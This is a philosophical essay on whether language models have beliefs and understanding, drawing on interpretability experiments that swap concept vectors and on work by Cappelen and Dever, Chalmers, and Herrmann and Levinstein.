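The best evidence so far about the inferential roles of individual states comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which studied internal states that several of Anthropic's Claude models can put into words. For each layer, Gurnee and colleagues calculated how a small change in the activation vector affects the model's final-layer state at the same point in the text and at later points, then averaged the result over a thousand passages. This gave them a vector for each token in the model's vocabulary. An activation with a large component along the vector for "spider" would tend, across many contexts, to make the model say "spider" at that point in the text or later.

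Gurnee and colleagues could then replace one concept with another by swapping the amounts of their two vectors in an activation and leaving the rest unchanged. For example, an activation with 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 unit of the "ant" vector would end up with 1 unit of "spider" and 5 of "ant". One of their prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but its vector was active in the middle layers. After they swapped "spider" for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

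They repeated this with 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the appropriate new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To check whether the "ant" vector simply contained some of the vector for "6", they also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answers, which suggests that the model was using the concept to find the answer.

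Gurnee and colleagues tested whether many inferences draw on the same state. They replaced the model's vector for "France" with its vector for "China" while it was completing sentences about France's capital, language and continent, and it gave the right answers for China. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap worked in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. Most failures occurred when the original concept's vector was only weakly active, so the model may have been using some other representation.

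The exchanges affected only some of what the model did with the same information. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" while it processed a question about the passage.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
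| Name the country's currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | In Spanish | In Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through, when it contains a French sentence | Yes | Yes |

The "Spanish" vector was active in all five tasks, so a probe for the language would have succeeded in every case, but only the first three tasks depended on the vector. The pattern was similar across eight passages. This complicates the idea that a concept has one role in a system, because the model seems to use one state to talk and reason about Spanish and something else to keep writing in Spanish.

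To compare these vectors with other representations of the same concepts, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations over many prompts that implied a concept without naming it, then split the average into a part built from the word vectors and a remainder. The first part accounted for about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation, but exchanging it changed the model's answer in 61 per cent of trials. Exchanging the much larger remainder changed the answer in 28 per cent, and in only 6 per cent when they stopped it from affecting the word vectors in later layers. Measures that compare networks by the distances between whole activation vectors would therefore give most weight to differences that matter little for this kind of reasoning.

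These states behave rather like the symbols in Fodor's language of thought, because the model can combine the same item with different questions and get different, appropriate answers. Exchanging "France" for "China" required no change to what the model had stored about either country. An atomist could take this as a sign that the symbol is separate from the beliefs that contain it. But the vector for "China" leads to "Beijing" only because the weights connect them, and the same vector would do nothing useful in a network with different weights. Role theorists and atomists can both accept the experiment, since it identifies the vehicle and shows what it does, but they disagree about what gives the vehicle its content.

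Gurnee and colleagues named each vector after the word it tends to produce, but a vector may represent more than that word. When they asked the model in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" were active. Replacing them with the vectors for "long" and "longer" changed the answer from the Chinese word for "big" to the Chinese word for "long". The state apparently does more than prepare the model to say an English word. Whether it is about size, or only about a group of words in several languages, is again a question about reference.

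Another practical limit is that the basic method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Most of the published results also concern one company's models, whose internals outsiders cannot examine. Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a small reproduction on an open model, but that is no substitute for repeating the main experiments.

Knowing which concepts are active in a model also does not establish what it believes. Chalmers points out that the same concepts can be active in a system that represents a proposition and in one that represents its negation, and that a system representing a proposition might believe it, want it to be true or merely suppose it. In one trial by Gurnee and colleagues, the vector for "orange" became active while the model was copying a sentence about a painting and following an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits. In another, the vector for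 "fight" was active because the model was going to use the word as a rhyme. Concepts sometimes became active even when the model was instructed to ignore them. In none of these cases would the vector alone justify concluding that the model believed anything about oranges or fights.

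## Attributing beliefs and understanding to language models, 2023–2026

Even a person's statement does not always show that she believes it. In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), the philosopher Stephen Stich described Mrs. T, who was young when an assassin shot President William McKinley in 1901 and often talked about it afterwards. In old age she began to lose her memory. When someone asked what had happened to McKinley, she still said that he was assassinated, but she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination was, or whether its victims die.

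Most people hesitate to say that Mrs. T still believes that McKinley was assassinated, even though she says the same words as before and may have the same sentence stored in her brain. She lost other beliefs gradually, and no single loss seems to have ended her belief about McKinley. Stich concluded that we attribute a belief to someone when the beliefs around it are similar enough to our own, and that how similar they must be depends on the context.

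Stich's case of Mrs. T suggests that believing one thing requires believing others, but it gives less support to holism. If Mrs. T had forgotten only who succeeded McKinley, nobody would doubt that she remembered his assassination. A molecularist can say that her belief disappeared along with the few others that matter, such as the belief that assassinated people are dead. An atomist can say that forgetting so much broke the connection between her word "assassinated" and assassinations. Current language models can easily answer all of Stich's questions. Models can have gaps in odder places, though. Some could name Tom Cruise's mother but, given her name, could not name her son.

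### Attributing beliefs together

Donald Davidson gave a different reason for treating beliefs as a set. A woman who takes an umbrella on a cloudy day probably expects rain and wants to stay dry. She would do the same if she wanted to get wet and believed that umbrellas attract water. Her behaviour is evidence for a combination of beliefs and desires, and an interpreter who changes one attribution has to change others to fit. To choose among the combinations, Davidson assumed that the person's beliefs are mostly true and coherent.

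Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the practice of predicting a system's behavior by attributing beliefs and desires to it. In one of his examples, a critic complained that a chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The complaint was useful to opponents, who could count on chasing the queen around the board. But nobody could have found this belief by searching the program for a sentence that expressed it, because the tendency came from many other instructions working together.

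Holism about attribution differs from holism about content. An atomist can agree that we must consider what a woman with an umbrella wants in order to work out what she believes, and still hold that her belief about rain gets its content from rain. Similarly, one can accept that evidence is holistic while denying that meaning is. Davidson's holism went beyond attribution, since he held that states would not be beliefs unless they fit into a largely coherent pattern.

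### From answering questions to a whole mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) use connections among mental states to argue that ChatGPT has a mind much like ours. They begin with what they regard as simple observations. If someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". If it says that John McDowell wrote *The Varieties of Reference* and someone tells it that Gareth Evans did, it acknowledges the mistake and corrects its answer. They then add what they call Holistic Network Assumptions.

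| If a system … | … then it |
|---|---|
| understands questions in English | knows what English words mean and how their meanings combine |
| reliably gives correct answers to varied questions on a topic | knows things about that topic |
| knows something | believes it |
| answers questions | performs actions |
| performs actions | has intentions |
| has intentions | has goals |
| can choose actions to suit its goals and answers to suit questions | can reason |

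Cappelen and Dever conclude that ChatGPT also has desires, which are not on this list. Having a goal may not be enough to have a desire. Chalmers points out that a thermostat plausibly has the goal of bringing a room to 70 degrees, but few people would say it wants anything.

The holism here concerns which attitudes a system has, not the contents of those attitudes. It implies that a system with knowledge has beliefs, and that one with intentions has goals. It does not imply that the content of a system's belief about Paris would change if the system learned something about Peru, so Fodor's instability objection does not apply. Fodor was a functionalist about attitudes and could have accepted most of the table.

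Cappelen and Dever also deny that they are functionalists. They treat answering a question as strong evidence of knowledge, not as part of what knowledge is. If someone finds Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, the possibility that he is innocent does not weaken the evidence against him. Similarly, they think Searle's room shows at most that a system could answer questions without understanding them, and its answers could still be excellent evidence that it understands. They say even a follower of Fodor who believed in minds with a single thought could accept their argument, because he could agree that we are unlikely ever to meet one.

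This neutrality has a drawback. If answering is an action by definition, inferring action from answering adds no doubt. But if each step is only probable, the doubts accumulate. Suppose that the steps from answering to acting, from acting to intending, from intending to having goals and from having goals to reasoning each have a 90 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones do. The chance that all four hold is then 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. These figures are invented. Nobody knows the real ones for language models, because confidence in these connections comes from experience with people and animals.

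### Which link is weakest?

The inference from correct answers to knowledge is fairly strong. Cappelen and Dever imagine Adam, who accepts that Anthropic's model Claude answered his question about the capital of Spain but denies that it knows the capital. They object that this denial makes the answer an unexplained fluke and leaves Adam no reason to consult Claude again. They add that teachers' tests would be pointless if correct answers did not indicate knowledge.

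Adam could reply that the answer isn't a fluke, because the model's training text contained it many times. He can rely on a printed almanac for the same reason. And a test that works for people may not work for models. Chen, Grimm and colleagues discuss the American bar exam in their 2026 review, *Machine understanding*. A high score is good evidence about a law graduate partly because it usually comes with experience and an ability to deal with new cases. GPT-4's high score need not come with either. So it may be reasonable to say that a model knows the capital of Spain, but this tells us less about what else the model knows than it would about a person.

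The step from answering to acting is weaker, because "answer" can mean two things. It can mean producing the right words in response to a question. William Woods's program of the late 1960s reliably did this for varied questions about flights, and anyone can observe that ChatGPT also answers questions in this sense, but it doesn't follow that either acted with an intention. "Answer" can also mean telling someone something on purpose. This does imply an intention, but simple observation doesn't establish that ChatGPT answers questions in this second sense.

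Cappelen and Dever could say that people observe answering in the demanding sense too. They think people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and would put the success rate at well over 99 per cent. Hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind or mistakes a neighbour for a machine. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, fooled people only briefly, whereas people still have the impression that language models understand questions after far longer conversations.

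But the figure comes from a time when nearly everything that could hold a conversation was a person. Someone who judged by conversation alone would have had the same success rate, so past success cannot show whether people detect minds or only fluent talk. Cappelen and Dever consider a similar worry, that people may be detecting other people rather than minds, and reply that readers readily attribute thoughts to fictional creatures with very different bodies. This shows that the judgement does not depend on a human shape, but it does not show that the judgement is accurate, because an author can stipulate that a creature thinks.

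Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, make two objections to this use of long conversations. The first is that models' accuracy can decline over many turns. This has limited force, since people also lose track of long conversations, and Cappelen and Dever warn against inferring from poor performance that there is no mind. They point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up but plainly have thoughts. The second, better objection is that even if a model stays consistent, its consistency may just strengthen the kind of illusion that ELIZA created, which Freire and colleagues compare to seeing faces in clouds. They allow that some attributions to machines may be correct, but a lasting impression of a mind is not by itself a reason to think so.

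### Running the argument backwards

Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn argued in 2023 that something can make assertions only if others can sanction it for asserting badly. A sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it, and they think nothing is good or bad for a language model. If they are right, language models make no assertions.

Cappelen and Dever can reply in two ways. They can deny that the missing capacity is necessary, especially if some people lack it too. A dying hermit whom nobody could punish or embarrass can presumably still assert that it is raining. Or they can accept that the capacity is necessary and conclude that models have it. If a detective has good evidence that Smith shot Jones, and someone objects that Smith owns no gun, the detective may conclude that Smith has a gun nobody has found. Similarly, if models clearly make assertions, and assertion requires interests,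 then models have interests.

Both directions are valid. If A cannot be true without B, a consistent thinker has to satisfy

P(A) ≤ P(B).

Someone who is 90 per cent confident that a model makes assertions, but only 30 per cent confident that it has interests, must change at least one of these figures if she accepts Butlin and Viebahn's claim that assertion requires interests. Cappelen and Dever rightly say that which one she should change depends on the evidence for each claim, but they overestimate the evidence for their own side. People can observe the model's words, but if a model without interests would produce the same words after the same training, those words are not evidence that it has interests.

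The connections in the table do not imply that a model that lacks a capacity also lacks beliefs. If a model has no goals, it has no intentions, performs no actions and, in the demanding sense, answers no questions. But it could still have beliefs, just as a completely paralysed person can know the capital of Spain without being able to say it. Showing that a model never answers questions would remove Cappelen and Dever's evidence for its beliefs without showing that it has none. To show that it has none, a critic needs a further premise, such as the functionalist view that a belief is a state that combines with desires to produce action. The critic therefore needs functionalism more than Cappelen and Dever do.

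### Explaining behaviour well enough

According to Millière and Buckner, Lederman and Mahowald proposed that a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them gives the most tractable explanation of what it does. They proposed this to explain how a model could invent "Marion Starlight" as a name for Robespierre. Their view is a form of interpretationism, as are Dennett's and Davidson's.

The explanation works well for the invented name. If the model intends "Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, we can predict that it will say Starlight opposed Danton and will correct a user who says Starlight died in old age. In principle, someone could predict the same sentences by doing billions of multiplications, but no person could follow the calculation. On Cappelen and Dever's view, this predictive success is evidence that the model has the intention. An interpretationist holds that having the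 intention consists in this success, so there is no further fact that the success could mislead us about.

Freire and colleagues distinguish useful "as-if" descriptions, such as calling a system's target a goal, from the claim that the system really has intentions, which they say needs separate support. An interpretationist will reject this distinction, but judging by behaviour alone has an awkward consequence. Block describes a machine that finds each of its replies by searching an enormous table of every possible conversation. Attributing beliefs to this machine would be as useful as attributing them to a person who spoke in the same way, so an interpretationist must either accept that it has beliefs or add a requirement about its internal workings. Millière and Buckner note that language models differ from such a machine because they produce text that their training data did not contain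 and can memorise only a limited amount. But an interpretationist who relies on this difference has to count internal facts as well as behaviour.

Jessica Pepp proposed in 2025 that a model might introduce a name without having any intentions, provided it had the more basic ability to have a particular thing in mind. She thinks it might get this ability from processing a prompt and its own earlier text. This requirement is weaker, but explaining why an internal state counts as having Robespierre in mind, and not another revolutionary, would still require a theory of content.

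### Logging a system's attitudes

Lewis proposed in 1974 that an interpreter should use more than behaviour. He imagined someone who knows everything about a man called Karl as a physical system and has to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers adapts this task to computers in a programme he calls propositional interpretability. The interpreter has to work out a network's attitudes from its structure, weights, activations and history, and perhaps its surroundings.

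Its long-term aim is a "thought log", a running record of what a system believes, wants and supposes. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then 80 per cent confidence that moving the queen to a certain square will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move. A complete log may be impossible, since a system that believes it is raining arguably also believes endlessly many things that follow from this, such as that it is raining or snowing. Chalmers suggests recording only active judgements, or letting engineers search for the attitudes that interest them.

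In a draft of January 2025 he assessed the methods then available.

| Method | What it could add to a log | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding where a network stores a fact by damaging and restoring its activations | A chosen fact, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris | Covers one fact at a time |
| Probes | Whether the network represents a chosen proposition | Training requires cases where the truth is known |
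| Sparse autoencoders | An open-ended list of active features, many of them concepts | Does not show how concepts combine into propositions |
| The model's written reasoning | Whole propositions, sometimes with goals and probabilities | Often inaccurate or incomplete |

In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues made some progress on detecting combinations of concepts. They trained separate probes to find the names and the countries in a short story, and another to detect which name went with which country. Using the probes together, they could tell, for example, that the network represented Greg as living in Italy. The method worked only for a fixed set of simple relations. It also detected something like belief, and Chalmers thinks it is not obvious how to extend probes to goals.

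Even with a perfect technique for reading activations, researchers would need a theory of content to decide what to write in a log of a model's thoughts. Chalmers thinks most theories draw on two principles. A state's content may depend on the information it carries, which suits perception, or on how the system uses it, which suits abstract ideas such as addition. Many philosophers now combine the two. Millière and Buckner add that a log entry can be mistaken only if something determines what the state is supposed to track, which they think usually requires facts about how training selected it. If so, an engineer could not write the log from the finished weights alone.

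Holism would make a log of a model's beliefs useless for tracking whether the model had changed its mind. Suppose the log contains the entry "Paris is in France" on Monday and again on Friday, after the developers have updated the model. If every change in role changes content, the two entries record different beliefs, and no English sentence expresses either of them exactly. Chalmers's own theory avoids this problem, because an update need not alter what a system would ideally conclude from a full description of the world. But an engineer would then have to find out what the model would ideally conclude, which is harder than reading its activations.

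### A reworded question

If a model gives different verdicts when someone rewords a question, it may be unclear which belief, if any, to attribute to it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state is enough like a belief to count as one. They assume that researchers have already found a candidate state and a way to decode it, such as a probe.

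- Accuracy: the decoded beliefs should mostly be true on settled questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- Coherence: they should be roughly consistent, follow the rules of probability, and stay the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same decoding method should work for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model should rely on the state in the way that a thinker relies on beliefs.

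A state can meet each standard to varying degrees. The accuracy and coherence standards resemble Davidson's assumptions about the people he interpreted. Lewis preferred to attribute the errors we would have made with the same evidence and training, which seems fairer to a model whose developers deliberately trained it on falsehoods. Herrmann and Levinstein use truth instead because it is much easier to test, though they allow that a standard like Lewis's may be better for models with specially prepared training data.

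Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is Lima south of Quito?" and "no" to "Is Quito north of Lima?" The standards apply to the model's internal state, so these answers do not settle whether it has a belief. A researcher could run the corresponding statements through the model and use a probe to measure its confidence in each. If the probe gives 0.9 for both, the model may have a stable belief that it failed to express for some other reason, perhaps the tone of the second question. If the probe gives 0.9 for one and 0.2 for the other, the state fails the coherence test, unless the probe is measuring something other than confidence.

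The researcher can check the probe on negations. A coherent thinker's confidence in a statement and in its negation must add up to 1, so if the probe gives "Lima is south of Quito" about 0.9, it should give "Lima is not south of Quito" about 0.1. She can also alter the state that the probe reads, to test whether the model uses it. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine shifting a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity and asking whether it would then recommend a newspaper for a walk in the rain. In the Lima example, she could ask the altered model which way to fly from Quito to Lima. If its answer is north, it was using the state to give directions.

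If the model relies on one state for directions but evaluates the reworded question differently, it would be misleading to say simply that it believes or does not believe that Lima is south of Quito. Chalmers suggests treating such cases as what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls in-between believing, where a person has no definite belief but may have one relative to a context. Mrs. T was probably another example at some stage of her illness.

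The requirement about rewording depends on knowing which sentences mean the same, and Quine could find no basis for sameness of meaning. Herrmann and Levinstein say that "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same confidence as "the dog is to the left of the cup", which is surely right for English. But a model that consistently treated the two differently might be using "left" in an unusual sense rather than contradicting itself. Even in English, it is easy to pair sentences carelessly. Herrmann and Levinstein also say that it would be puzzling if a model had very different beliefs about "Seven is larger than two" and "Two is smaller than or equal to seven". The second sentence is weaker, because it would be true even if the numbers were equal, so coherence requires only that the model be at least as confident of it as of the first.

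Probes had done badly by these standards. In an earlier study, Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true statements from false ones. The probes were right more than 80 per cent of the time on a set of common facts, but only 40 to 60 per cent once the set included negations such as "Paris is not the capital of France". They had evidently learned something that merely correlated with truth in the original statements, so the result doesn't show that the models lacked beliefs. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities could differ between positive and negative wordings. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as weak evidence against uniformity, but note that better decoding methods might find a common pattern.

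In their 2026 survey, Millière and Buckner report similar doubts about measuring a model's degree of confidence. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argued in 2025 that a model's reports of its own confidence vary with the randomness in how it generates text. The result of asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers depends on settings the user controls. And the probability of the next word is not the probability that a proposition is true, as the joke about the moon and cheese showed for Field's theory. These criticisms make it harder to give a precise number, but a model's confidence might still be real and hard to measure, as a person's often is.

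### Understanding without believing

A student can believe a formula because her teacher told her so, without understanding it. Physicists can use frictionless planes to understand how real objects move, although they do not believe such planes exist. Understanding therefore needs separate treatment from belief, and a system might have some understanding even if it had no beliefs.

Chen and colleagues divide accounts of machine understanding into two main kinds. On model-based accounts, a system understands something because of what is inside it, such as a representation of how the thing works. On ability-based accounts, understanding consists in what the system can do. To compare the two, they imagine two programs that predict how far an object will fall. One looks up the time in a table of measurements. The other calculates

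d = ½gt²

where d is the distance, g the acceleration due to gravity and t the time. On a certain test, the table gives the right answer 83 per cent of the time and the formula only 76 per cent, because the formula ignores air resistance.

If understanding consisted only of scoring well on this test, the program with the table would understand falling objects better. Someone who holds a model-based account can say that the other program understands more because it represents how distance depends on time. Someone who holds an ability-based account can reach the same conclusion by counting performance on new cases. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, the formula gives about 30.7 metres, while a table with entries only for whole seconds gives no answer. But someone then has to decide which new cases matter, and looking inside the program may be the best way to predict how it will handle them.

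Some philosophers add a requirement about history. On this view, a program that labels a picture "class 949" is classifying it as a strawberry because people trained the program on pictures of strawberries. Others require experience, perhaps because they think nobody can fully understand love without having felt it. Chen and colleagues don't choose among these accounts, but they want researchers to say which one they are using and whether they count a test result as understanding itself or only as evidence of it.

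Their classification fits the older debate about content quite well. Internal models and abilities together cover much of what Block included in a symbol's role, and the requirement about history corresponds to Dretske's appeal to training and Kripke's appeal to chains of use. So two people can agree about everything a text-only model can do and still disagree about whether it understands "strawberry", because one of them thinks understanding also requires a suitable connection with strawberries.

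### Partly understanding a word

On all of these accounts, understanding comes in degrees. A system that represents Newton's laws has a deeper model of the planets than one that represents only Kepler's, since Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. A system can also understand something better by having a wider range of abilities or more direct connections with it. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that receives pictures as well as text plausibly has a deeper understanding of strawberries than one that receives only text.

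Understanding strawberries is different from understanding the word "strawberry". A shopper who knows nothing about how strawberries grow can understand the word perfectly well. A holist who thinks that every belief about strawberries contributes to the word's meaning has to deny this difference, and has to say that a botanist's discovery about the plant changes what she means by "strawberry".

Such a holist also has trouble explaining how a model could partly understand a word. If a word's total role in the model fixes its meaning, then the model fully grasps that meaning, even if it differs slightly from the usual one. To say that the model only partly understands "strawberry", we need a meaning it has not fully grasped, and that meaning must come from something other than the word's present role in the model.

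In 1979, Tyler Burge described a man who has had arthritis in his joints for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints, and the man accepts the correction. According to Burge, the man had a false belief about arthritis because he only partly understood a word he shared with his doctor and other speakers. If his own inferences alone fixed what he meant, his word would have stood for some broader ailment that he did have in his thigh, and he would have had nothing to correct. A model that makes the same mistake could be in the same position, provided its words share their meanings with those of the people who wrote its training text.

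A holist can measure degrees of understanding by how closely a word's role in a model resembles its role for an expert. This requires a measure of similarity, and it treats the word's role for the expert as the standard for everyone. Rapaport's view that each new fact about elephants adds to a thinker's understanding raises the same question of what that understanding is approaching.

The holist has an easier answer if role determines content without being identical to it. Suppose, as in Lewis's proposal, that a word keeps its meaning as long as a thinker accepts any two of three central inferences. A model that accepts only two would then mean the same by the word as one that accepts all three, but understand it less well. Mrs. T could likewise have kept meaning assassination by "assassination" while she understood the word less and less, and have lost the belief about McKinley only when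 too few of the inferences remained.
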